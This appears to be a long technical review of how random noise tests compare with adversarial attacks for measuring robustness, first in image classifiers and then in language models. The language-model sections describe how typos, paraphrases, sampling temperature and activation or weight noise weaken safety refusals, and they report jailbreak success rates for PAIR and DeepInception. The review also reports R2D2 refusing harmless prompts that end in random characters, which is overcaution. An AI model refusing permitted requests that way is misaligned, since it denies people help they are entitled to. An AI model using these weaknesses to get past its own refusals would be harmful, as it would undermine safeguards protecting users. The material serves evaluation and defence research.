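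No single noise-score threshold identifies attack-resistant networks across all designs, even at a large radius. In *PRBench*, ViT-L, a large pre-trained network with a different design from ResNet-18, scores 88% at radius 0.12 after ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and 91% after noise training, but its accuracy under AutoAttack is zero in both cases. The ordinarily trained ResNet-18 also has zero accuracy under AutoAttack, with a noise score of 47%. The 41-point difference between the two ordinarily trained networks therefore reflects their design or pre-training, not any resistance to this attack.

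Adversarial training with a weak attack can also produce a misleadingly good score on noise tests. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against FGSM, a single-step attack. The network kept 84% of its correct answers under noise at 0.12, compared with 37% for an ordinary network, but its accuracy under multi-step attacks was below 0.1%.

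### Ranking models that resist attacks

A developer who already uses adversarial training needs to know whether a noise score can pick the best of several adversarially trained models. *PRBench* includes seven such models for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Five use variants of PGD training that either search for errors slightly differently or penalise the network for answering differently on clean and attacked pictures. Another uses AT-PR, a hybrid method that finds several adversarial examples for each picture and trains on the one with the largest region of errors around it.

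| Training | Accuracy without noise | Noise score, radius 0.12 | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 95.46% | 44.01% |
| PGD | 83.83% | 94.85% | 46.34% |
| KL-PGD | 87.55% | 94.72% | 44.77% |
| TRADES | 83.34% | 94.55% | 48.99% |
| CLP | 81.47% | 94.54% | 49.05% |
| MART | 82.26% | 93.93% | 46.94% |
| ALP | 73.98% | 93.24% | 48.41% |

The rank correlation between the last two columns is about −0.7. *PRBench* does not report this figure, which was calculated from the published table and rests on only seven models. A correlation at least this strong, in either direction, would arise by chance about one time in ten. The two columns count different pictures, but that does not explain the reversal. The correlation is about −0.8 if both columns count all pictures, and about −0.9 if both count only the correctly classified ones.

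The trend across all ten models hides this reversal. Adding the three ResNet-18 models that did not train against attacks (standard training, uniform noise and the noise-focused method of Robey and colleagues) changes the rank correlation to about +0.4 and the Pearson correlation, which takes account of the size of the gaps, to +0.93. Nearly all of the +0.93 comes from the distance between two groups of models. One group scores at most 70% under noise and 0% under AutoAttack, and the other scores at least 93% and 44%. Within the better group, the models that do best under noise tend to do worse under attack.

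In these seven models, the noise score rises with accuracy on unaltered pictures, with a rank correlation of about +0.9. That would fit the idea that noise mainly detects pictures very close to an error, since a more accurate network probably has fewer such pictures. Adversarial training tends to lower this accuracy while increasing resistance to attacks, which would produce the reversal.

Results from other networks don't support this, however. Four of the transformers in *PRBench* (the same type of network as ViT-L) each come in five adversarially trained versions. The four sets have rank correlations of −0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6 between noise score and AutoAttack accuracy, and in each set the noise score falls as ordinary accuracy rises. With only five models per set, these figures could easily be due to chance. The safest reading is that noise scores don't reliably rank models by resistance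 to attack when all of them have trained against strong attacks.

*PRBench* also tentatively suggests that developers may have little practical need for training methods designed specifically for noise, because adversarial training already works so well against it. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir nevertheless developed one, and their results show a further difference between robustness to noise and robustness to attacks. Their method generates adversarial examples by combining gradient steps with random movement, then gives less weight to the most extreme ones. They compared it with six other forms of adversarial training, using two networks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

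In all four comparisons, the new method had the best noise score of the seven at 0.12 and the lowest accuracy under attack. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, for example, it scored 93.4% under noise, compared with 92.6% for PGD training. Under C&W, another strong gradient-based attack, its accuracy was 30.5%, compared with 44.9% for PGD training. A developer who chose the new method for its noise score would have gained less than one point of accuracy under noise and lost 14 points under attack. Across the seven methods, the rank correlation between the two scores, calculated from the published figures, is about −0.8 and −0.6 for the CIFAR-10 networks and −0.1 and 0.0 for the CIFAR-100 networks.

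The method's lower attack robustness seems to come from the way it generates training examples. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir attribute it instead to the weighting, which stops the network from concentrating on worst cases. But in their comparisons, removing the weighting left C&W accuracy on the same network practically unchanged at 30.3%, and adding the weighting to ordinary PGD training left it at 44.7%. The training examples therefore made a large difference to the network's resistance to attacks, while the noise score changed by about a point.

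## Can gradient scores and rare-event sampling stand in for an attack?

A plain noise test only counts failures. An evaluator with access to the model can also measure how close each noisy input came to causing a failure and compute the gradient, which points towards errors that random noise almost never produces. Several scores use this information to estimate the worst case more closely without running an attack.

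### What the gradient predicts

A classifier's loss measures how wrong its answer to a picture is. If the gradient of the loss at a picture has entries g₁, g₂, …, then a small perturbation δ changes the loss by about g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …, which is called the first-order approximation. Under this approximation, an attacker who can change each pixel value by up to ε raises the loss most by adding ε where the gradient is positive and subtracting ε where it is negative. The loss then rises by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, which is one form of the gradient norm. If the limit ε instead applies to the perturbation's Euclidean length, the largest rise is ε times the gradient's Euclidean length.

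Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) derive this rule in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* and point out that the terms tend to cancel under random noise. A single gradient computation therefore measures sensitivity along the direction that a noise test nearly always misses.

They also tested the rule on CIFAR-10 networks that shared one design but had been trained to resist attacks by different methods and to different degrees. Whatever the training method, a network's average gradient norm almost determined how many images a PGD attack could make it misclassify. But the attack could change each pixel value by only 0.5% of the pixel range, about a sixth of the 8/255 limit common in CIFAR-10 tests.

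The approximation gets worse with distance because the gradient changes. Doubling the size of a perturbation doubles the first-order term but roughly quadruples the leading error. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) shows how suddenly this can matter. It includes CIFAR-10 networks trained on FGSM, a single-step attack. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that such training is equivalent to penalising the gradient norm when ε is small. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 74.7% at a limit of 2/255, 61.6% at 4/255 and zero at 8/255, although the 8/255 network still classified 84.9% of unaltered pictures correctly. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) repeats an explanation from earlier work that single-step training can reach a solution where no linear function approximates the loss well.

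One result for transformers is more encouraging. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, trained a Swin transformer on ImageNet with a penalty on its gradient norm and no adversarial examples. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.4 percentage points below that of an adversarially trained version for perturbations of up to 1/255, 1.2 points below at 2/255 and 4.5 points below at 4/255. Lowering the gradient norm can thus make a model more resistant to attack, at least for perturbations this small. The penalty barely helped a ResNet-50 with ReLU units, whose gradients change abruptly, but it worked well with smooth units in their place.

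They also measured gradient norms in existing ImageNet models, and compared pictures that survived a ten-step PGD attack with pictures that did not:

| Model | Training | AutoAttack accuracy | Average gradient norm | Norm, PGD failed | Norm, PGD succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 0% | 3,013 | 0.03 | 3,021 |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 35.0% | 57 | 12 | 87 |
| Swin-B | Ordinary | 0% | 3,892 | 546 | 3,983 |
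| Swin-B | Adversarial | 56.2% | 37 | 11 | 76 |
| Swin-L | Ordinary | 0% | 2,408 | 286 | 2,453 |
| Swin-L | Adversarial | 59.6% | 34 | 7 | 76 |

The gradient norm easily separates ordinary from adversarially trained models, and strong noise usually does too. The gradient norm also puts the three adversarially trained models in the right order, but three models are too few to establish a ranking.

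The comparison between pictures is weaker than it looks. The averages are consistent only if the last column includes pictures that the model misclassified before any attack, and in the adversarially trained models these make up more than half of that group. In the first row, PGD failed to fool the ordinary ResNet-50 on about 25 of 10,000 pictures, which had an average gradient norm of 0.03, but AutoAttack succeeded on all of them. Their gradients were probably too small to guide PGD.

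### Why confidence distorts the score

Two-class logistic regression, a simple linear model, shows how a gradient can be tiny when an error is close. The model computes a weighted sum, and the size of that sum is the predicted class's lead over the other class. *Towards an intrinsic definition of robustness for a classifier* (Giraudon, Gripon and colleagues, 2020) shows that the exact distance to the boundary is −ln(e^ℓ − 1)/‖β‖, where ℓ is the loss, ‖β‖ is the length of the weight vector, and the numerator equals the lead.

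Suppose the lead is 2 and the weight vector has length 1, so the boundary is 2 away. Multiplying all the weights by 10 leaves the decisions and this distance unchanged but makes the model far more confident, so the gradient norm of the loss falls from 0.12 to about 0.00000002. A better score is the lead divided by the gradient norm of the lead, which equals 2 both before the change (2/1) and after it (20/10).

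### CLEVER and the steepest slope nearby

For a curved function, the slope at the picture x is not enough to bound the adversarial distance, because the lead g(x) may fall faster further away. A Lipschitz constant L limits how fast a function can change anywhere in a region. If the lead can fall by at most L per unit of distance, an attacker must travel at least g(x)/L to bring it to zero. This lower bound on the adversarial distance is valid if L holds throughout the region the attacker crosses.

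The difficulty is finding L, which is the largest gradient norm of the lead in the region. The CLEVER score, which Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, estimates it from samples:

1. Draw 1,024 random points from a ball around the picture, compute the gradient norm of the lead at each, and keep the largest.
2. Repeat this 500 times to get 500 maxima.
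3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. Extreme-value theory says that the maxima of many independent draws can follow only a few families of distribution, and this is the family with a finite upper end.
4. Take the fitted upper end as L and divide the lead by it. The score cannot exceed the radius of the ball.

CLEVER takes 512,000 gradient computations to produce one score for one rival class. The C&W attack that Weng and colleagues ran for comparison took 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures. CLEVER therefore needed more computation, but its score did not depend on any particular attack.

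A valid lower bound cannot exceed the distance at which an attack has succeeded. Weng and colleagues compared average scores with average C&W attack distances for 11 networks and three kinds of target class, using straight-line distance. In 5 of the 33 comparisons, the average score, which was meant as a lower bound, exceeded the average attack distance. For one small CIFAR-10 network, the averages were 0.599 for the score and 0.262 for the attack. For Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, the score exceeded the attack distance on 15% to 25% of images, but for two other ImageNet networks it did so on at most 4%.

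CLEVER's ranking of models was also unreliable. With randomly chosen target classes, it put the three ImageNet networks in the reverse of their order under C&W. ResNet-50 had the lowest CLEVER score but needed the largest change under C&W, although three networks are little evidence.

Part of the problem may be that the samples fell too far from the picture. They were drawn from a ball of radius 5, and nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball is close to its surface. If the draws from this 3,072-dimensional ball were uniform, even the closest of 512,000 points would typically be about 4.98 from the picture. In one of the CIFAR-10 networks, C&W found errors at an average distance of 0.195, much closer than the samples.

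### How a staircase hides the slope

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, raised the more basic objection that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." The paper's counterexample is a layer that rounds the input before passing it to the rest of the model.

Suppose a model has a single input x between 0 and 1, and its lead is 1 − 10x. At x = 0 the lead is 1, the slope has size 10, and the model fails once x passes 0.1. Now suppose the model first rounds x up to the next multiple of 1/255. The lead then stays flat between sudden drops of about 0.04. The model fails just above 0.098, so it is no safer than before. But the slope is zero everywhere except at the drops, which random sampling has no chance of hitting, so CLEVER measures only zero slopes and gives its highest possible score.

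Strictly, the method does not apply to a staircase, because a sudden drop has no finite Lipschitz constant. Goodfellow therefore replaces each drop with a very steep ramp. This makes the true constant finite but enormous, so a correct bound would be close to zero. If the ramps cover one billionth of the line, 512,000 samples have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of landing on any of them. Computers can accidentally produce a similar effect, without warning the user, when they round a very small gradient to zero.

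*On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), by CLEVER's developers, responds by keeping the rounding when the model runs forwards but computing the gradient as if the rounding layer passed its input through unchanged. On an ImageNet network with random target classes, adding coarse rounding lowered the average score from 0.356 to 0.262, and adding image compression lowered it to 0.278, so neither layer made the network look safer. This fixes the problem in the staircase example if the tester knows which layer is responsible and has a good substitute for its gradient. The score is still an estimate rather than a bound, and there is no obvious substitute when a network has learned to mask its gradients during training.

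Gradient masking had already misled many researchers. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at one leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Their attacks, which used the same substitute gradients among other techniques, defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. Later tests with AutoAttack showed that overstated robustness was more widespread. According to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one of 49 defences, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 of them.

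Random noise tests are useful here because they need only the model's answers. Rounding the input barely changes how many noisy copies fail, which helps explain why simple noise tests could expose defences that gradient attacks had not broken. Athalye and colleagues list as a warning sign any error that a gradient attack missed but 100,000 or more random draws find. But the absence of such signs is weak reassurance. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn that the full list of signs does not catch every case.

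Some methods compute a guaranteed upper limit on L instead of sampling. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) computes limits for regions around individual inputs. On two networks, one trained conventionally and one trained for smoothness, these limits were consistent with PGD's success rate at the same radius. *LipShiFT* (2025) designs a vision transformer around such a limit and reports AutoAttack results competitive with those of convolutional networks. Because the limits are guaranteed, masking cannot push them below the true L. But *Does Order Matter* (2026) notes that tight limits are difficult to compute for deep networks, and a loose one may give a guaranteed distance too small to be useful.

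### Estimating very rare failures

Multilevel splitting, a technique that physicists developed for rare events, is another way past the limits of plain sampling, besides gradients. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) uses it to estimate the noise error rate itself, even when that rate is so low that no noisy copy would fail in an ordinary test. The method needs a score s for each noisy copy that measures how close the copy is to failing, such as the highest wrong class's score minus the right class's. The copy fails when s reaches zero.

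1. Draw 10,000 noisy copies and compute s for each.
2. Find the level that the top tenth of the copies reach, and discard the rest.
3. Duplicate the survivors at random until there are 10,000 again.
4. Move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it below the level or outside the permitted noise. This spreads the duplicates out, so that they approximate fresh draws from the part of the noise above the level.
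5. Repeat from step 2 with a higher level each time, until the level reaches zero. Multiply the shares that survived each round.

Each round estimates a probability of about one in ten, and 10,000 copies are enough to estimate that accurately. The product of these probabilities can be extremely small. If twelve rounds each keep a tenth of the copies and 30% of the last set fail, the estimated error rate is 3 × 10⁻¹³. Plain sampling would need about 3 trillion draws to produce one failure on average.

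Webb and colleagues checked splitting on a small collision-detection network with 500 safety properties. Exact methods had already shown that 172 of these could be violated. Splitting found a violation of all 172, typically in about 3 seconds each. Plain sampling with 10 billion draws took about 3 minutes per property and missed eight of the rarest violations. On larger image networks, splitting and plain sampling agreed wherever failures were common enough for plain sampling to measure.

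Splitting lets a noise test support adversarial distances that plain sampling cannot reach. For example, if σ is 0.1 and the boundary is flat, about 23 rounds are enough to support a distance of 1. At 1,000 random steps per copy in each round, this takes about 230 million model runs, which is feasible for a small network but far more than a gradient attack needs.

Splitting is also partly a noise test and partly an attack. Each round keeps the copies closest to failure, so the method is a search guided by the model's scores. When it succeeds, it produces failing inputs that an attacker could use directly. Unlike an ordinary attack, it also estimates how common the failures are.

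When splitting finds no failures, the result is much less informative about what an adversary could do. Webb and colleagues stop once the running estimate falls below e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰⁹, and report zero. They would therefore report zero for a picture if the only errors were in a small enough region right next to it, even if the picture were easy to attack. They acknowledge that against an effective adversary, the distance to the nearest failure may matter more than how common failures are.

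### Bounds, averages and samples

A limit on sensitivity implies robustness around an input if it holds at every point there. The gradient norm measures sensitivity at only one point, and CLEVER measures it at a sample of points. Splitting estimates the probability of an error under the noise distribution. All three measures can be low even when there is an error close to the input, if the error lies in a small region that the samples missed or that adds little to the probability.

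*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) proves what a language model's sensitivity to prompt edits implies about its robustness, and the reverse. The thesis measures how far the model's output probabilities shift when someone edits a prompt, on a scale with maximum C. To calculate the robustness score R, it takes the worst shift within ε edits of each prompt, divides it by C, averages the result over prompts and subtracts that average from 1. If no prompt's output can shift by more than L per edit, then R is at least 1 − Lε/C. In the other direction, a high R implies only that the worst shift is small on average. With R at 0.99, the output for one prompt in 100 could still change completely if the outputs for the others did not change at all. A noise test can miss even more, because it also averages over the edits to each prompt.

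Maloyan also warns that the largest sensitivity in a sample cannot exceed the true constant L, so substituting a sampled value for L gives no guarantee.

Even a correct value of L might not help much with text. For the formula to guarantee anything against 20 token changes, L must be below C/20, so no single change could shift the output by more than 5% of the maximum. A useful model can hardly meet that condition on every prompt, because adding "not" to a question should often reverse the answer. The formula also covers only prompts within the chosen number of edits, so it excludes jailbreaks that rewrite the whole request.

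## How much does random noise weaken a language model's refusals?

Faint noise changes an image's pixel values slightly and leaves the image looking the same. Text has no equivalent, because any change to a character turns it into a different one. Researchers can also add noise at several places in a language model, and their choice determines what a failure rate measures.

### Where noise can enter

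| Where | Random change | Measure of size |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | Replacing, inserting or deleting characters | Share of characters |
| Words | Dropping or swapping whole words | Share of words |
| Wording | Paraphrasing the request | Similarity in meaning to the original |
| Embeddings | Adding Gaussian noise to each token's embedding | Standard deviation |
| Activations | Adding noise to the numbers that one layer of the model passes to the next | Length relative to the activation |
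| Weights | Adding noise to the model's parameters | Standard deviation |
| Sampling | Letting the model pick less probable tokens | Temperature |

These perturbation sizes have no common scale, so a 2% failure rate under typos is not comparable with a 2% failure rate under embedding noise. Anyone who can send a prompt can change its characters or wording, and people often do so by accident. For this reason, *Can Typos Cause Harm?* (Zinjad, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2026) studies typos and paraphrases as a safety problem separate from deliberate attacks. Adding noise to embeddings, activations or weights requires control of the model itself. Dubey and colleagues use embedding noise as an attack, whereas *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2024) uses it as a defence.

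Temperature affects only how the model picks tokens, not the input. At temperature zero, known as greedy decoding, the model always picks the most probable token. Higher temperatures make it more likely to pick other tokens.

Noise in the text can change the request. One wrong letter turns "bomb" into "comb", and a model that then answers has not failed. Strong noise can also reduce the answer to nonsense, which a judge that only checks for refusal phrases would count as a failure. If the judge looks for usable harmful content instead, it would count the nonsense as safe, and the measured failure rate could fall as the noise gets stronger.

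### Noise stays near the request, but most jailbreaks leave

Noise and attacks on images usually stay within the same small distance of the original image. Random typos also stay close to the original prompt, but most jailbreaks move further from it. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) analysed seven jailbreak methods and found that they push the model's activations past a safety boundary, into a region where the model is less sensitive to harmful content.

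Suppose a request has 20 tokens, each with an embedding of 4,096 numbers, and the model complies with 2% of copies that have noise added to their embeddings. The request is a point in 81,920 dimensions, so noise with standard deviation σ typically has a length of about 286σ. Under the half-space model, the nearest failure is 2.05σ away, about 139 times closer than a typical noisy copy. In the CIFAR-10 example with a 1% failure rate, the nearest failure was 24 times closer.

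An attacker who can only type may be unable to use that nearest failure, because most points in embedding space don't correspond to any text. The calculation also doesn't cover a jailbreak that wraps the same request in a 200-token story. The longer prompt has 220 embeddings instead of 20, so it lies in a different space, and the half-space model gives no distance to it.

Attacks such as GCG, which append a string and leave the request intact, are a partial exception. A random string of the same length comes from the same set of strings that GCG searches.

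### What 25 random variants can do

Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024) made an early measurement of how much random text noise weakens refusals in *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*. They tested 17 open models on 450 harmful requests, with 25 random variants of each. Three of the six kinds of noise inserted a random string before, after or inside the request. The other three replaced, inserted or deleted single characters throughout it. The number of characters inserted, replaced or deleted was 5% of the request's length, so most variants were still readable. The models used greedy decoding, so any change in the answer came from the noise.

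The judge graded 25 answers per request and could make a mistake on any of them, so the team labelled 1,220 sets of answers by hand. When the noise replaced characters, the judge wrongly found at least one compliant answer in 20% of the sets that had none. Requiring three compliant verdicts cut this error rate to 5%, but missed 10% of the sets in which the model had complied. The team chose a separate threshold for each kind of noise.

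The most effective noise raised the share of requests that succeeded by roughly 11 to 21 percentage points on safety-trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and by 32 points on the much smaller Qwen 2 0.5B. On GPT-4o, a closed model tested separately in November 2024, deleting characters raised the share by 9 points.

Character noise weakened refusals more than inserted strings did. On Llama 3 8B, the three kinds of character noise added 12 points on average, compared with 2 for the three kinds of inserted string. A random string at the end of the request, the noise most similar to the optimised attack GCG, was among the weakest kinds, adding between 2 and 10 points on the five safety-trained models of this size.

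Each of these figures is the share of requests that succeed within 25 tries. That share grows with the number of tries, so it is not a noise error rate. For deleted characters, a request counted as a success if at least two of its 25 variants succeeded. A request with a noise error rate of 10% would meet that threshold about 73% of the time, compared with about 3% for a request with a rate of 1%. The test therefore mostly detects requests with noise error rates of at least several percent.

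### Why typos do more than inserted strings

Vega and colleagues suggest that character noise works better than appending a string because it produces token sequences that still convey the request but differ from those the model learned to refuse. A tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, has a fixed vocabulary that usually lacks misspelt words, so it breaks them into several unfamiliar pieces. Appending a string leaves the request's own tokens nearly unchanged. Consistent with this explanation, changing more characters generally raised the success rate further, while lengthening the appended string made little difference.

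Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) found in *When Is Noise Response Universal?* that, at the same corruption rate, replacing characters altered the token sequence 4 to 10 times as much as dropping whole words. Part of that gap arises because the rate is a share of characters in the first case and a share of words in the second. Replacing 5% of characters damages about 23% of five-letter words, whereas dropping 5% of words affects only 5%.

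They then measured how far noise shifted the next-token probabilities of 18 language models on 1,000 ordinary sentences. Removing words shifted all the models by nearly the same amount, with a spread between models of 2.0% of the average. Character noise increased the spread to 4.8%, largely because models split damaged words into tokens differently. A ranking of models by their sensitivity to typos may therefore partly reflect differences between their tokenisers.

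Differences between models explained only 0.7% of the variation between individual responses under word noise and 4.6% under character noise. Most of the variation must come from the sentences and from chance, which suggests that sensitivity to noise is more useful for telling prompts apart than for telling models apart. But the sentences were harmless and the measure was a shift in probabilities, so these results don't show whether refusals follow the same pattern.

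### Noise, resampling and two designed attacks

In an appendix, Vega and colleagues compare random noise with PAIR and with DeepInception, an attack that asks for nested fictional scenes in which characters work out how to fulfil the request. PAIR used 27 queries per request, and the other methods used 25. The table adds the published gains to each model's success rate without noise. It also includes results from sampling 25 answers to the unaltered request at temperature 1. For every method, an attack counts as successful if the judge marks even one answer as compliant, so judge errors inflate the success rates in every column that involves repeated tries.

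| Model | One greedy answer | 25 sampled answers | Best of six kinds of noise | DeepInception | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 34% | 33% | 22% | 97% |
| Llama 2 7B | 15% | 26% | 40% | 81% | 99% |
| Llama 3 8B | 24% | 45% | 49% | 48% | 99% |
| Phi 3 Small | 17% | 40% | 56% | 95% | 100% |
| Vicuna 7B | 41% | 87% | 72% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 47% | 77% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
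| Mistral 7B | 65% | 92% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Zephyr 7B | 86% | 98% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

PAIR succeeded on nearly every request to every model, so a forecast based on the noise results would have greatly underestimated its success on the Llama models. The models ranked in almost the same order by vulnerability to DeepInception as by vulnerability to noise, although four tied at 100% under DeepInception.

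The attacks' success rates probably overstate how much harmful help they obtained. Vega and colleagues note that both attacks tend to water down the request. In one example, the prompt asked for an insulting reply to a proud parent's post. The noisy version produced an insult and PAIR produced a restrained review of the child's dancing, but the judge counted both as successes.

Sampling 25 answers without noise worked about as well as random noise on five of the eight models. Noise was clearly better on Llama 2 and Phi 3, and sampling on Vicuna. Both methods may often succeed on the same requests, those the model is almost equally likely to refuse or comply with, so any disturbance can change the result.

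*The Instability of Safety* (2025) tests sampling noise alone. It sends 876 harmful prompts to four models at four temperatures with five random seeds each, which gives 20 answers per prompt from each model. Five of those answers use greedy decoding and should be nearly identical, so fewer than 20 are independent.

High temperature seems to affect refusals more than it affects the model in general. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) found that internal features of Qwen2.5-7B associated with refusal were active less often at temperature 2 than at temperature 1 in the first few tokens of an answer, while equally common comparison features did not change. When a model's greedy answer was neither a refusal nor harmful, only 0.7% to 1.4% of its answers at temperature 2 were harmful. Sampling noise therefore rarely makes a harmless answer harmful, and the main risk is that it removes a refusal.

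### A model that learned to refuse gibberish

Adversarial training protects image classifiers against random pixel noise as well as attacks. The evidence for language models is less encouraging. Vega and colleagues tested R2D2, a version of Zephyr 7B that its developers had trained against GCG strings of a fixed length, about 20 tokens. With a random string of 25 characters, close to the length used in training, 26% of harmful requests succeeded within 25 tries, compared with 94% for ordinary Zephyr. R2D2's rate was 20% with 50 characters but 71% with only 5. Image classifiers usually show the opposite pattern, with protection against perturbations smaller than those used in training but not larger ones.

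R2D2 also refused harmless prompts that ended in random characters. It answered 82% of them with a 5-character string, 45% with 25 characters and 41% with 50. Ordinary Zephyr answered at least 84% at all three lengths. R2D2 had apparently learned, at least in part, to refuse any prompt that ends in gibberish, so a test with long random strings would overstate how well it recognises harmful requests. Attacks that deleted characters from harmful requests still succeeded on 86% of them, compared with 96% for ordinary Zephyr.

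An evaluator can add the same noise to harmless prompts to check whether the model refuses those too. If it does, a low error rate on noisy harmful requests is weak evidence of safety.

### Do refusals survive a paraphrase?

Paraphrases resemble jailbreaks more than random noise does, because both change a prompt's wording but keep its intent. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) uses about 10,000 harmless prompts, made up of 2,000 originals and their paraphrases. For each prompt the model refused, the paper finds the five most similar prompts that the model answered. It then scores how differently the model processed the refused and answered prompts, based on the token embeddings, the token probabilities and how improbable each text was overall.

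A model's refusal rate predicted this score poorly. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused about 4.7% of the prompts, but 41% of Mistral's refusals exceeded the threshold for serious inconsistency, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's. The average scores were closer, at 0.74 for Mistral and 0.67 for Qwen, so the threshold exaggerates the difference.

The score is also an indirect measure of inconsistency. It rises when the accepted prompts' tokens are less similar to the refused prompt's. The accepted prompts can come from anywhere in the collection, not just from paraphrases of the same original. A count of how often the decision changes within each group of paraphrases would be easier to interpret.

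Every prompt is harmless, so the results concern mistaken refusals. To learn about jailbreaks, a tester would have to paraphrase harmful requests and count how often the model complies after refusing the original. That is harder to do fairly because some of the paraphrasing methods soften or strengthen key words, and a softened request may be mild enough that the model is right to answer it.

### Noise in the activations

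In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) tested whether random changes inside a model can break its refusals. For each of 100 harmful requests, they tried 1,000 random directions, each time adding a vector in that direction to every token's activations at one layer. The models refused every request without the vectors, but with them Llama 3.1 8B complied in 4.6% of cases and Qwen2.5-7B in 3.8%. The vectors' length was a sizeable fraction of the activations' own length, but Llama's score on a general-knowledge test fell by less than one point.

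Compliance varied much more between topics than between these two models. Llama complied in 13% of cases involving fraud or deception and in 0.1% of those involving economic harm or sexual content. As with the ordinary sentences, random noise seems better suited to ranking prompts than to ranking models.

Stronger noise did not always produce more failures. In a separate test on one request, Falcon3-7B's compliance peaked at 3% and then fell as the noise vectors got longer, because the answers became incoherent and the judge counted them as safe.

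The half-space model, which assumes a flat boundary, gives a rough idea of what a chosen direction might achieve. If 4.6% of random directions in 4,096 dimensions break the model's refusal of a request, a vector pointing straight at the boundary could be about 38 times shorter and still break it. However, Korznikov and colleagues doubt that one direction explains their results. They also tried directions that correspond to recognisable concepts, and the ones that broke refusals had almost nothing in common with a known refusal direction. They think these vectors disrupt the process that leads the model to refuse.

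Models also seem to correct small disturbances. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) found that activations from natural text lie in basins, regions where later layers keep nearby points relatively close together. In Llama 3 8B, refusals and compliant answers occupy separate basins, and pushing an activation into the refusal basin at a single token made the model refuse a harmless request. This is the reverse of a jailbreak, but it shows how a model could correct weak noise in most directions and still change its behaviour when pushed in a specific one.

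Counting failures reveals little when the noise is too weak to change the model's answer. *Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much perturbing a model's activations lowers the probability of its original answer. This can detect a weakening refusal before the model stops refusing. Some inputs were vulnerable at every layer, which again suggests that fragility depends partly on the prompt. After robustness training, a different layer was the most vulnerable, so a test that always perturbs the same layer could make a retrained model look safer than it is.

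### Noise in the weights

In *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of changing three models' weights by the same distance in a random direction and in the most damaging direction a gradient search could find. They tested the models on safety, mathematics, coding and general knowledge.

When changed in random directions, the models behaved almost normally up to a certain distance and then rapidly lost their abilities. Safety lasted about as long as basic language ability in the Llama and Qwen models but failed much sooner in the Mistral model. In the worst direction, every score collapsed at the smallest distance tested. The contrast between random and worst-case changes is the same as for images, but the worst-case result is not a jailbreak, because a model that has lost its language ability cannot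 give much harmful help even if it no longer refuses.

Developers routinely make a milder change to models by rounding their weights to save memory. This rounding isn't random, but like random noise, it isn't aimed at refusals. In tests by Vega and colleagues, rounding weights and activations to 8 bits changed success rates by less than 5 points. Rounding the weights to 4 bits raised the average success rate of noisy requests by about 10 points on Llama 3 8B but hardly changed it on Llama 2. It lowered the rate on Qwen 2, apparently because the answers got worse.

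Chen and colleagues also argue that if a small change to a model's embedding weights breaks the model, some change to its input must break it too. The model multiplies its input by a matrix of these weights, so changing that matrix can have the same effect on the next layer as changing the input. But the input that breaks the model may be a blend of tokens that nobody can type. The argument also covers only the embedding weights, whereas the search for the worst direction could change weights throughout the model.

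## Can a few random attempts forecast the result of many?

An attacker limited to random changes can still make thousands of attempts, and only one has to work. Developers would like to make about a hundred attempts per request and use the results to predict the outcome of thousands. To do this, they need to know how the success rate varies between requests, not only its average.

If a single attempt on a request succeeds with probability p, at least one of N independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. The table applies this formula to three invented models. On each, 1% of single attempts succeed.

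| Success rate per attempt | ASR after 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every request | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 50% for 2% of requests, zero for the rest | 1% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Widely spread, below about 0.1% for half of the requests | 1% | 31% | 55% | 71% |

If the average success rate per attempt is 1%, the attack success rate (ASR) after 100 attempts per request can be anywhere from 1% to 63%. It reaches 63% only if every request has the same 1% chance of success on each attempt. A test with a single number of attempts, such as the one by Vega and colleagues with 25 variants per request, gives only one point on the curve of ASR against attempts.

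### Best-of-N

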